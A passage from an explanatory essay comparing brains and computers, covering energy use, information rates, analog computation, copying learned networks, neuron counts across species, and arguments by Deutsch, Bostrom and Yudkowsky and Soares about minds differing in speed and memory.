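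The brain uses much less energy than a computer would to do the same work. An A100 GPU performs 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second and draws up to 400 watts, according to *Neuromorphic Computing* (Jung, Kalcher and colleagues, 2023). Reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 51 of these GPUs, which would draw about 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much as a brain. Across Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the ratio of the GPUs' power use to the brain's runs from 10 to 100,000. Newer chips and numbers with fewer bits would reduce it.

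Jung and colleagues claim a larger advantage for the brain, eight orders of magnitude over the best supercomputers. They assume that the brain does 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts, and that each operation takes less than 10⁻¹⁸ joules. But 20 watts divided by 10¹⁸ operations a second is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, 20 times their upper limit. This correction brings the advantage below seven orders of magnitude, even if their count of operations is right.

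The comparison reverses when the brain and the chip both do a computer's work. A person carries out less than one instruction a second, so the brain uses more than 20 joules per instruction. An A100 uses about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, a trillion times less. The brain's efficiency therefore depends on whether we measure it on a brain's work or a computer's.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in their review *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but their behaviour carries only about ten. Meister explained the lower figure to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, using the example of a typist copying a text. In one second, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters, and choosing one of 1,000 possibilities takes about ten bits.

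The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that hitting a different key counts, but hitting the same key harder or blinking between letters does not, because the text stays the same. The estimates for typing, perception and memory tasks are all around ten bits a second, although the tasks use different senses and muscles.

For comparison, The New York Times (2024) gives about 5 million bits a second for streaming high-definition video and 262 million for a typical American home's internet connection. These figures count every bit sent, whether or not it matters to anyone. In a video of someone reading a text aloud, the words make up only a tiny part of those 5 million bits.

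By Meister's standard, many computers are slow too. A chess position usually has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one takes about five bits. An engine that examines 500 million positions a second and moves every five seconds therefore produces about one bit a second. The output rate of an engine or a brain is a poor measure of how much computing went into the output.

The figure also leaves out much of what the brain controls. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, found the result convincing for conscious tasks but thought that unconscious ones such as walking might have much higher rates. Walking over rough ground requires constant small adjustments to many muscles to avoid falling. Ten bits a second is therefore best understood as the rate at which people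 can deliberately make choices or tell others what they know.

### Counting molecules instead of operations

A common objection to all these comparisons is that counting operations treats the brain as a digital computer. Carlsmith replies that his estimates assume only that enough arithmetic can produce the same behaviour as the brain, however the brain does it. This answers the objection for his question, but not for people who quote 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the speed of the brain, which is a claim he avoids.

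One could instead count physical events. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, define a "bio-op" as a small molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. They estimate that a human body performs 10²⁰ to 10²² of these a second, about as many as the logical operations all the computers on Earth perform in that time.

The calculation assumes that a body uses 100 watts, that bio-ops use 1–10% of this power and that each one takes 0.1 to 1 electronvolt (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). These inputs give 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁰ bio-ops per second. The published range is more than ten times too high, and seems to be based on the entire 100 watts.

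Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁹ bio-ops a second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by ten firings a second, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 molecules released at each synapse. Counting the firings of neurons and synapses instead gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, and counting only the information in the neurons' pulses gives a few trillion. Their figures for the brain's speed therefore range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁹ a second, depending on what is counted.

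The comparison with the world's computers counts molecular events in the body but logical operations in the computers. A transistor moves many electrons each time it switches, so counting physical events in computers would give a much higher number too. Many of the body's bio-ops just keep cells alive. They may be information processing in a physicist's sense, but a computer wouldn't have to reproduce them to hold a conversation.

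Lloyd and Reilly cite David Deutsch's conjecture that a universal quantum computer could efficiently simulate any structure in nature. An ordinary computer with enough memory can in principle do any computation a quantum computer can, so the conjecture would mean that a brain does not differ in principle from such a computer. Lloyd and Reilly do not claim that life can compute things that computers can't.

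### Brains as analog computers

A digital computer changes a value in separate steps, but the voltages and other physical quantities in an analog computer can change continuously. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, illustrate the difference with a quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, roughly as charge leaks through a neuron's membrane. An analog machine needs one circuit whose output feeds back into its input, making the voltage fall in this way. A digital program repeatedly reduces a number by 1%. After 100 steps, a starting value of 1 has fallen to 0.3660, while the exact answer is 0.3679. With 1,000 steps of 0.1%, the program gets 0.3677. The falling voltage doesn't perform a definite number of operations, but a digital computer can approximate it as closely as desired by taking more steps.

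In the biology part of the review, Frank Delvigne, Alex Fedorec and Daniel Garza argue that living systems "form a distinct class of analog computers". For example, cells can add, because when two genes produce the same protein, its concentration settles at the sum of what each gene would produce alone. Cells can also multiply, because the rate at which two kinds of molecule join is proportional to the product of their concentrations.

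Their definition of computation covers any living system that turns inputs such as temperature into outputs such as growth, so it applies to bacteria as much as to brains. Brains are partly digital, since a neuron either fires or doesn't, but the exact timing of the firing and the levels of chemicals around the neuron can vary continuously.

Even if brains are analog, they may not be able to solve problems that computers can't. An exact voltage could have infinitely many digits, and an ideal machine that could use them all could solve problems that no Turing machine can. Olivier Bournez, who wrote the review's section on theory, writes that this power depends on unlimited precision and a complete absence of noise. An analog machine that has to give the right answer despite arbitrarily small disturbances can compute exactly what a Turing machine can.

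Noise also makes a simulation easier. If a voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and random fluctuations shift it by about one millivolt, other parts of the brain can distinguish only about 100 levels, which seven bits can represent. A computer that stores the voltage in 16 bits makes rounding errors hundreds of times smaller than the fluctuations, so using more bits would add almost nothing to the simulation's accuracy.

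This is a good reply to the claim that brains differ in principle, but it is much less useful for estimating how much computing a simulation would need. Noise limits how many digits each value needs, but not how many values there are or how often a program must update them, and these account for nearly all of the 28 orders of magnitude in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates. By comparison, LineShine's theoretical peak is only about 15 times higher with 8-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones.

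A simulation can't always leave out noise. Bacteria search for food by swimming in a straight line and then turning at random, and they swim further before turning when conditions are improving. Without the randomness they would search badly. A program can imitate this with random numbers, but the programmer has to know what kind of noise to add. The simulated bacterium won't follow the same path as a particular real one, but the real one wouldn't repeat its own path if it started again, so a fair test is whether the two behave alike on average.

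In practice, it is hard to find out which details matter. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had yet built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. LineShine would have far more than enough power to simulate 302 neurons at all but the finest levels of detail, so slow hardware was not the obstacle.

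### Copying what a network has learned

A large difference between brains and digital computers, which no measure of speed or memory captures, is whether what they learn can be copied to other hardware. Anyone who trains a neural network on one digital computer can copy its parameters to another, where it will work the same way. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls this *immortal computation*, because what the network has learned can outlast the machine. In *mortal computation*, the knowledge is tied to one piece of hardware and is lost with it. Brains are mortal in this sense, since each person's synapses are adjusted to that person's own neurons and would be useless in another brain.

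The distinction also exists among silicon chips. Ulmann and colleagues describe analog chips that store each parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. No two devices are quite alike, so a network becomes less accurate when copied from one chip to another, and engineers have to train it further on the new chip.

Hinton suggested that a network might have to be mortal, with its knowledge lost when its hardware dies, in order to use little energy. Digital circuits use power to make every transistor behave as a reliable switch, so that all copies of a chip give identical results. A network that learned to work with the quirks of its own cheap, imprecise parts could avoid using that power. If he is right, the brain's low energy use and the impossibility of copying its knowledge have the same cause. This is plausible but unproven, as analog chips still lose much of their advantage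 when they convert signals to digital form.

Copying a digital mind or a trained program saves the time needed to train it again. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a person needs two or three decades of growth and education before doing productive work, while a digital mind could start as soon as there was hardware to run it. Moravec noted in 1998 that developers spent months or years training speech programs, but every customer's copy was "born" fully educated.

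The parameters of Llama 3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Downloading them over the typical American home connection would take about seven hours. At ten bits a second, the rate at which people pass on what they know, it would take about 20,000 years. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a good teacher doesn't transmit the state of every synapse and can rely on what the student already knows. But the slow rate explains why every student still has to do most of the learning again.

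A brain can inherit a general plan and some ways of learning through its genes, but not what a parent has learned. Moravec puts the human genome at a few billion bits. That is less than a thousandth of the information in Llama's parameters and far too little to specify 100 trillion synapses.

Copies of a digital network can also combine what they learn. If 1,000 copies each train on different text, the developer can average the corrections to their weights and apply the result to every copy, so each learns from all the text. Companies already train large models this way across many chips. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that share their memories every hour.

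A faster brain would not gain this ability. A person who thought a thousand times as fast could learn and talk faster, but would still have to explain and demonstrate things to others, who would still learn at their own speed. Digital networks that are built differently from each other also lack this ability, because a parameter in one has no counterpart in the other. One network can learn from the other only by training on its answers.

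## What differences in size and speed do among brains

Engineers can run a program on a faster computer and see what changes. Nobody can add neurons to a human brain or speed it up in the same way, but comparing brains that naturally differ in size and speed is a rough substitute. Mammals' brains range from less than a gram to several kilograms, and people think more slowly as they age. If a larger or faster brain can do something that a smaller or slower one of much the same design can't, the difference in behaviour comes from quantity alone.

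### Counting neurons

Weight is a poor guide to what a brain can do, since elephants and whales have heavier brains than people. Correcting for body size puts people first, with brains about seven times as large as you would expect for a mammal of their weight. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that this measure wrongly ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, which do better on cognitive tests.

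In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a fast way to count neurons. They grind a piece of brain in detergent, which destroys the cells but not their nuclei. Each cell has one nucleus, so they stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, count those in a small sample under a microscope and multiply. To find what share of the cells are neurons, they use a stain that sticks only to the nuclei of neurons. If a millionth of the liquid contains 2,000 nuclei and the stain marks half of them, the piece had about a billion neurons. The method doesn't measure how the neurons were connected.

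An average human brain has an estimated 86 billion neurons. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts this at roughly three times the number in a gorilla or an orangutan, and describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) reports that the human brain weighs as much as expected for a primate brain with that many neurons. The share of its neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, is also normal for a primate.

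### Where an elephant keeps its neurons

In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) applied the method to an African elephant.

| | Human | African elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Brain weight | about 1.5 kg | 4 to 5 kg |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 257 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 69 billion | 251 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 5.6 billion |

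The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps coordinate movement. It holds most of the brain's neurons in other mammals too, but the elephant's share of 97.5% is exceptional. One possible reason is the trunk, which contains about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle, according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* (2025). The elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has only a third as many neurons.

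Elephants are a counterexample to the idea that the animal with the most neurons is the most intelligent. Herculano-Houzel proposes instead that neurons in the cortex matter most. This fits people and elephants, but whales are a problem for it. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons, roughly twice the human number, in its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. They counted cells in thin slices, so their figures may not be strictly comparable with Herculano-Houzel's, but a twofold difference is hard to dismiss. Pilot whales may have abilities that nobody knows how to test. More likely, the number of neurons matters only in combination with how they are connected and what they control.

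### More capacity or a new mechanism?

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that a general increase in capacity separated people from other primates. Capacity here is how much information a brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reject theories that credit a single special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds, because people also outperform other primates on tasks that don't require any such ability.

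One such task is to find the odd one out among three wooden objects. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to get it right 90% of the time, and chimpanzees needed 2,208. Children aged three to five needed 203, and six-year-olds needed 96. The gap in memory is also large. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

Cantlon and Piantadosi use the sequence ABAB to explain how extra capacity could produce a new ability. Somebody who can remember only three letters at a time sees ABA or BAB, and never sees a pair repeat. With room for one more letter, they can see the pattern. This is a clear case of a small increase in capacity crossing a threshold, but the threshold applies to spotting the pattern at a glance. An animal that already knew the rule could follow an endless string of As and Bs by remembering just the last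 letter. An animal might also learn that B follows A from many separate pairs.

They also cite a theorem that a computer whose memory grows too slowly with the length of its input can recognise only patterns that a finite-state machine can recognise. This is weaker support because the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, while apes and people have brains of limited size. The theorem shows that more memory can bring new abilities, but it doesn't show that this happened in human evolution.

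Their biological explanation is that human ancestors evolved a denser cortex. Density helps explain why crows, with small but tightly packed brains, match monkeys on many tasks. It fits people less well. The human brain has the normal weight for a primate brain with that many neurons, which suggests that people have more neurons than other primates but don't have them packed unusually tightly.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that human and animal minds differ in kind. Animals can learn that two things look alike, but on this view only people can reason about relations between relations. For example, a child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

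The argument depends on how animals pass tests as well as whether they do. In one test, an animal shown two identical objects must choose another identical pair, and an animal shown two different objects must choose another mismatched pair. Joël Fagot and colleagues taught two baboons and two people a version with sets of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. When the researchers cut the set shown first to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

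Penn and colleagues think the baboons were judging how much variety each set contained. One measure of variety is entropy, which is 4 bits for 16 different icons, 1 bit for two different icons and 0 for any number of identical icons. For an animal that relies on variety, two different icons are therefore much harder to tell from identical ones than 16 different icons are. People seem instead to check whether any of the icons differ.

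The best evidence that an animal can use analogies comes from a chimpanzee called Sarah. Later tests with geometric shapes showed that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill, which a person would see as a different relation. Sarah also seemed to recognise that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, but nobody has repeated that result.

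Cantlon and Piantadosi take partial success as evidence that animals have a weaker form of the human ability. They point out that chimpanzees trained with symbols for "same" and "different" do better at matching relations, as do young children who have words for those relations. Penn and colleagues argue that an animal that passes by another method has not shown the ability at all. But they accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, so they have to explain how the new mechanism arose from an older one.

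Fagot's result is hard to explain with the capacity theory, since two icons should take less memory than 16. Comparing two relations might take a lot of capacity even when there are few icons, but unless researchers can measure capacity separately, this explanation is circular, because the only evidence of insufficient capacity is the failure it is supposed to explain. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure, and call for experiments that test whether it causes the differences.

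One approach is to overload people's memory. Adults who have to remember something else while solving analogies rely more on what objects look like and less on how they are related. This shows that relational reasoning needs capacity, but people could still have a special mechanism that stops working when memory is full. A better test would reduce the load on an animal. Researchers could keep every object in view and provide symbols for the relations, then set new analogies in which the matching pairs look nothing alike. Success would favour the capacity theory, while failure by animals known to remember enough for the task would favour a separate mechanism.

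When animals fail to reason about relations, their upbringing could be the reason. Edward Wasserman suggests in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) that they might do better if they had the experiences that prepare children for it. Nobody yet knows what those experiences are. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, attributes the apparent break between human and animal minds to the extinction of our closest relatives. If they were still alive, we might see a series of small steps.

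### When early results fade

Comparisons between species provide little evidence about the effects of speed, because neurons work at broadly similar speeds in all mammals. Ageing provides better evidence. Salthouse (1996), in *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition*, proposes two ways in which slower thinking becomes worse thinking. One is that the early steps of a task can take so long that little time is left for the later ones, which are often the hardest.

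Speed can also limit what a brain can compute when there is no time limit, because brains forget. Suppose you have to multiply 7 by 8, 6 by 9 and 4 by 12 in your head, then add the three products, and you forget each result after ten seconds. If each step takes two seconds, you have the products after 2, 4 and 6 seconds and the sum after 8, when you still remember the first product because it is only 6 seconds old. If each step takes four seconds, you have the products after 4, 8 and 12 seconds and would finish the sum after 16, but you forget the first product after 14. If you work it out again, you forget the second before you can finish adding, and this keeps happening however long you have.

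Halving the speed in this example cuts the number of results you can bring together from five to two. But a slow thinker can still solve the problem with a better method, adding the first two products before working out the third. Every result is then at most 8 seconds old when it is needed, and the sum is ready after 20 seconds.

Salthouse expects people to adapt to lower speed, for example by relying more on solutions they remember. He compares this with the opposite case of programmers, who rewrote their programs as computers became faster. In his computer models, lower speed usually made many kinds of processing somewhat less efficient and seldom eliminated any of them. The loss is therefore usually gradual, though it may make a particular problem unsolvable.

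The main evidence is statistical. In a 1993 review, Salthouse found that age accounted for about 16% of the variation in people's scores on cognitive tests. After he adjusted for differences in speed, age accounted for only 3–4%. This fits his theory, but it doesn't prove that slowness causes the other losses. If ageing damages the brain in a way that harms both speed and memory, adjusting for speed will also remove much of the link between age and memory. Salthouse says speed is a major cause, not the only one. His results also can't directly support Cantlon and Piantadosi, who make no claim about differences within a species.

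### How many variables people can relate at once

A running total works because people can add numbers two at a time. Other problems are harder to divide into steps. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argue in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* that the limit on thinking is the number of variables a person can relate at once, rather than the number of items they can store.

Halford and colleagues estimate that adults can usually consider at most about four variables together, though they describe this limit as soft. For example, your choice of restaurant may depend on how much money you have, which is a relation between two variables. If the importance of the occasion affects the choice more when you have plenty of money, you have to consider three variables together. If hunger also makes you spend more, but only when you aren't poor, there are four.

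In one study, researchers asked 30 academics and graduate students about the most complex interaction between factors that they could confidently interpret in an experiment. Ten said two factors, 14 said three and six said four. The outcome counts as another variable, so the most common answer again gives a limit of four variables. These are self-reports, but other researchers had reached similar estimates by testing memory and visual search.

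People deal with more complicated problems by breaking them into steps or by combining several variables into one. Velocity, for example, is distance divided by time, but a driver can treat it as a single number on a dial. This leaves room to think about other variables, but it hides the relation between distance and time. To work out what happens to the velocity if the same journey takes half as long, the driver has to think about distance and time again.

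Notes and notation help with both. Halford and colleagues discuss a puzzle that most people find surprisingly hard: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? On paper, you can call today *t* and write *t* − 2 + 5 = Friday. That simplifies to *t* + 3 = Friday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step makes a small change to the line before, and the paper stores the rest, as the tape does for a Turing machine.

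Paper helps people follow a method more than it helps them invent one. Somebody has to see how to turn the puzzle into an equation, and Halford and colleagues argue that planning the steps requires understanding how the parts of the problem are related. If those relations exceed the limit of a person's working memory, they may be unable to find the method alone, even though they could follow it once taught. So limits on working memory could affect which methods people discover, though others can then learn those methods through education.

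The effects of brain differences are hard to separate from those of culture. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. In *Taking symbols for granted?* (2008), Lupyan asks whether external symbol systems produced the gap between human and animal minds.

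Notation has changed faster than brains. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analysed sequences of signs that hunter-gatherers made more than 40,000 years ago. By its measure, the sequences could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia, but less than later protocuneiform. The two stages of protocuneiform are at most a few centuries apart, far too little time for people to have evolved larger brains.

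Culture helps an animal only if the animal can learn from it. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project in which researchers taught a child and a bonobo to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months, and tested them around the age of two. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could use word order to tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water. It had more trouble with long requests and with those that named two objects, such as peas and sweet potatoes. This suggests a limit on memory, although one bonobo and one child cannot show how general it is.

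## Arguments about minds that differ only in speed and memory

A child and a bonobo differ in much more than memory, and nobody can change the speed or memory of a living brain without changing anything else. Philosophers instead imagine minds that differ only in speed and memory. They ask whether two such minds could understand the same things, and whether a mind could run so slowly that it stopped being a mind.

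### Deutsch's argument for a common range

David Deutsch thinks that no machine will ever be capable, in principle, of a kind of thinking that people are incapable of. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asked him why, he gave an argument about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which he means a program that can do every kind of thinking people do. It goes roughly like this:

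1. The brain is a universal machine, so it can run any program that doesn't need more speed or memory than it has.
2. Every limit that a person's hardware imposes is therefore a limit of speed or memory.
3. People can increase both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. Specialised hardware is no exception. If one part of the brain produces love or mathematical insight, it does so by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with other parts, and a device that computed the right signals could do the same job.
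5. So a suitably equipped person could grasp any idea that an AGI could grasp. People and AGIs have the same range.

In *David Deutsch*, a podcast by the company Sana that seems to date from September 2025, Deutsch supported the first step by pointing out that people can imitate a universal Turing machine by mental arithmetic. He also said that a person, a chess engine and a language model have hardware on the same level and differ only in their programs.

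This creates a gap in the argument. A computer running a chess engine has universal hardware too, but the engine will never explain anything. To get from the first four steps to the fifth, Deutsch needs to assume that every program able to explain things in general can explain everything that has an explanation. He believes this, but he presents it as a guess in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He allows that there might be levels of universality between AI and a universal explainer, and only "tentatively" assumes that there are none.

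The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some ideas are as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch doubts that quantum mechanics is beyond an ape's hardware. He thinks an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone could rewrite its brain at the level of individual neurons. Apes have less memory, but he guesses that this would not matter, since people never use all of theirs at once. While talking to Patel, for instance, he was not using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano.

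That is weak evidence, because unused knowledge still takes up space, and forgetting how to play the piano would not obviously free up the kind of memory people need to follow a long sentence. A gorilla has about a third as many neurons as a person, and nobody knows whether a human mind would fit into that many. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that capacity separated people from other primates, it wouldn't fit.

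Patel objected to the third step, saying that people can't expand their memory and speed arbitrarily or easily. He also doubted that all people have the same range now. In one survey, 21% to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy and could not do such things as add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that a group that large can't have defective hardware, so the difference must lie in what they have learned and want to learn. He compared them with somebody who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study.

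Patel then cited the 0.8 correlation between the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families. Deutsch answered that adults might unknowingly treat children with similar traits in similar ways. He had already said that genes can influence a person's software as well as their hardware. If so, even a perfect correlation between twins would not show whether hardware or software was responsible.

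Patel's doubt about expanding the brain is harder to answer. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that connecting a brain to a computer does not remove the brain's limits. Only the artificial part can keep growing, and the biological part eventually becomes unnecessary. Deutsch can reply that the whole system is still the same person. Even if it is, this shows only that the person could become something that understands the idea, which is compatible with Rees's suspicion about people as they are.

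Other critics point out that a universal machine needs unlimited memory, which people don't have. Finite memory limits how complicated a theory a mind can hold, and these critics consider that a qualitative limit. Deutsch answers that people can use tools. He likes a remark he attributes to Einstein, that Einstein and his pencil were cleverer than Einstein alone.

But a pencil can help somebody reach a result without helping them understand it. The Lean version of the 2026 proof that OpenAI's model found for an Erdős problem is 1.2 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, a person could check it in about 140 days without sleep and be sure that the theorem was true, with no idea why. That proof also has an 18-page version, which a mathematician can understand. If some theorem has no short proof, people may only be able to know that it is true, while a mind with more working memory might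 see why. This would be a difference in practice, since the definition of a difference in principle allows unlimited memory, but giving people more time would not remove it.

### One word in 32,000 years

The first step of Deutsch's argument implies that a person could do a language model's work by hand. A model like Llama 3.1-405B does about two operations per parameter to produce one token, or 8 × 10¹¹ in all, so a word takes roughly 10¹² operations. A person who did one operation a second without stopping would need about 32,000 years to produce one word, and over three million years to produce a 100-word answer.

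People also make mistakes. Someone who got one operation in 1,000 wrong would make a billion errors per word. If the mistakes were independent, doing every operation nine times and taking the majority answer would reduce the expected number of errors to about 0.1 per word, but each word would then take 285,000 years. The model could probably tolerate many small errors, so this much repetition may be unnecessary.

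Sharing the work would help more. Eight billion people dividing it perfectly would finish a word in about two minutes. In practice they would take longer, because each layer of the network needs the previous layer's results, and somebody has to carry those results around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by the writer Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 students in a stadium pass numbers to each other for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. At one operation a second each, they would have done 20 million operations, which is one fifty-thousandth of what the language model needs for a single word.

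In principle the person and the computer can compute the same things, but in practice the person can't produce even one word. Deutsch would answer that the person can use a computer. In the Sana interview he says that an AGI that thinks fast is simply an AGI with a fast computer, which a human can have too. He accepts that speed matters. A pure mathematician who could think ten times as fast would do ten times as much thinking, although an astronomer waiting three years for satellite data would still have to wait.

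The AGI's whole mind runs on the fast computer, though, while the person's thinking still runs on neurons. A computer on a desk speeds up only the work its owner can hand over to it, so Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup. If a mathematician can delegate only half her work, even an infinitely fast computer just doubles her output. Deutsch says that language models have perhaps doubled his speed at writing, which is what you would expect if they had taken over half the job. To get the AGI's speedup, a person would have to speed up the brain itself, and nobody knows how to do that.

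Deutsch does not regard today's AI systems as slow or small versions of a person. He praises language models as tools but calls them "almost the opposite" of AGI, and says he sees no sign of the right kind of program. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that human thinking is mainly about choosing one's motivations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test in which a future model would solve quantum gravity and explain why it had picked that problem, and Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. GPT-6 Astra solved open problems in Epoch AI's test, but a mathematician had chosen them, so its success does not meet this condition. The success does make it harder to claim that such programs only spread existing knowledge.

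### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom expects machines to surpass people in the quality of their thinking as well as its speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary, describes the three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, 53 minutes would feel like a year, and a cup's half-second fall from a table would seem to take 83 minutes. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope with how slow the world seems by having a tiny body or living in virtual reality.

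A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best on tasks that its members can divide among themselves, and it improves with more members or better organisation.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. It can do things that people can't do in practice. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to the advantage people have over other animals, or over people who lack some particular mental ability.

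Each form of superintelligence has a different *direct reach*, the tasks it could do as it is. Bostrom thinks their *indirect reach* is the same, because each could eventually create the others and have them do the work. A very fast human mind, for example, would have time to design a better one. This resembles Deutsch's view that range is equal in principle, but Bostrom's argument depends on the starting point. His speed superintelligence begins with a human mind, which already knows how to do research.

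According to the summary, a speed superintelligence can do anything a comparable collective one can. One mind working ten times as fast can do ten people's jobs in turn, but ten people can't divide up a chain of thoughts in which each depends on the last. Someone working ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. The exception is a group whose members know different things.

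Research by large groups may be an example of poor returns from adding minds. In the discussion below the summary, one participant claims that significant discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames poor organisation. Another, who had worked on graphene, replies that the easy experiments came first and each later one was harder. The claimed fall is based on lists of important advances, which tend to include a limited number per decade. The number per scientist would therefore drop as science grew, even if every scientist remained equally productive.

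Deutsch is sceptical about adding copies of the same mind. When Sana's interviewer asked about a billion minds like his, he said that two might be an advantage, but that exact copies would compete for the same job. He thought two lifetimes in succession would be better than two at once. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a 2024 interview with Naval, he added that if an AGI copies itself on one computer, each copy gets half the memory and half the processing time. He is right that copies need hardware. His argument about jobs is weaker, because copies don't have to stay the same. A thousand of them could study different subjects and, if they were digital networks of the same design, pool what they had learned.

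Quality is harder to separate from speed, because with enough paper and time a person could imitate a quality superintelligence step by step. The two still improve in different ways. Doubling a computer's speed halves the time for every task, whereas a better method may cut one task from centuries to seconds and do nothing for most others. The gains that Koch and colleagues measured were uneven in this way because new solvers could skip nearly all the cases in some problems but not in others. Better quality in this sense is usually a difference in how quickly the required time grows with the size of the problem.

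A person who wants to imitate a better mind also has to know which program to follow. Someone with an infinitely fast computer could break most ciphers by trying every key, because the method is obvious, but to cure a disease they would first have to work out what to compute. A monkey couldn't use the same computer even to get food, because it wouldn't know how to give it instructions.

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay written before his book of the same title, Bostrom (2009) puts the speed of an artificial neuron at a million times that of a biological one. He then says that better architectures and learning algorithms may be even more important than processing power and memory, though harder to predict. The tests of old and new solvers support this for some kinds of problem. In neural networks, algorithms and hardware are harder to rank, because the advantage of transformers over older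 designs seems to grow with the amount of computing.

### Ten thousand times as fast

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate how fast a digital mind could think. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while by their account neurons fire at most 100 times a second. Even if it took 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one neural pulse, which they consider a generous allowance, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. This estimate leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares say scientists have no consensus on that work, but would be surprised if it took many more steps in a row.

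Their estimate is about serial steps, and it assumes enough circuits for all the neurons to work at once. At a few hundred transistors per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need tens of trillions of transistors, not counting those for the 100 trillion connections. A general-purpose computer has to share its processors among the neurons. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, simulating it at 10,000 times its speed takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or between four and five LineShines. If the simulation has to track the voltages inside each neuron, it takes about 45 million LineShines.

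The distance between parts would not be a serious obstacle to a machine thinking 10,000 times as fast as a brain. If signals take 10 milliseconds to make a round trip between parts of the brain, they would have to take one microsecond in the machine. Light could make that round trip in a machine up to 150 metres across.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat better thinking as an advantage in addition to speed. They also argue that a small advantage can be decisive, and give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were much like those of the people they conquered. But the conquistadors had better weapons, so their example shows what knowledge and technology can do and is not evidence of what a faster brain would add.

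### A dog's mind at high speed

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. At 10,000 times normal speed, those thousand years would take about five weeks. Vinge evidently expected that it would not, although he thought the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

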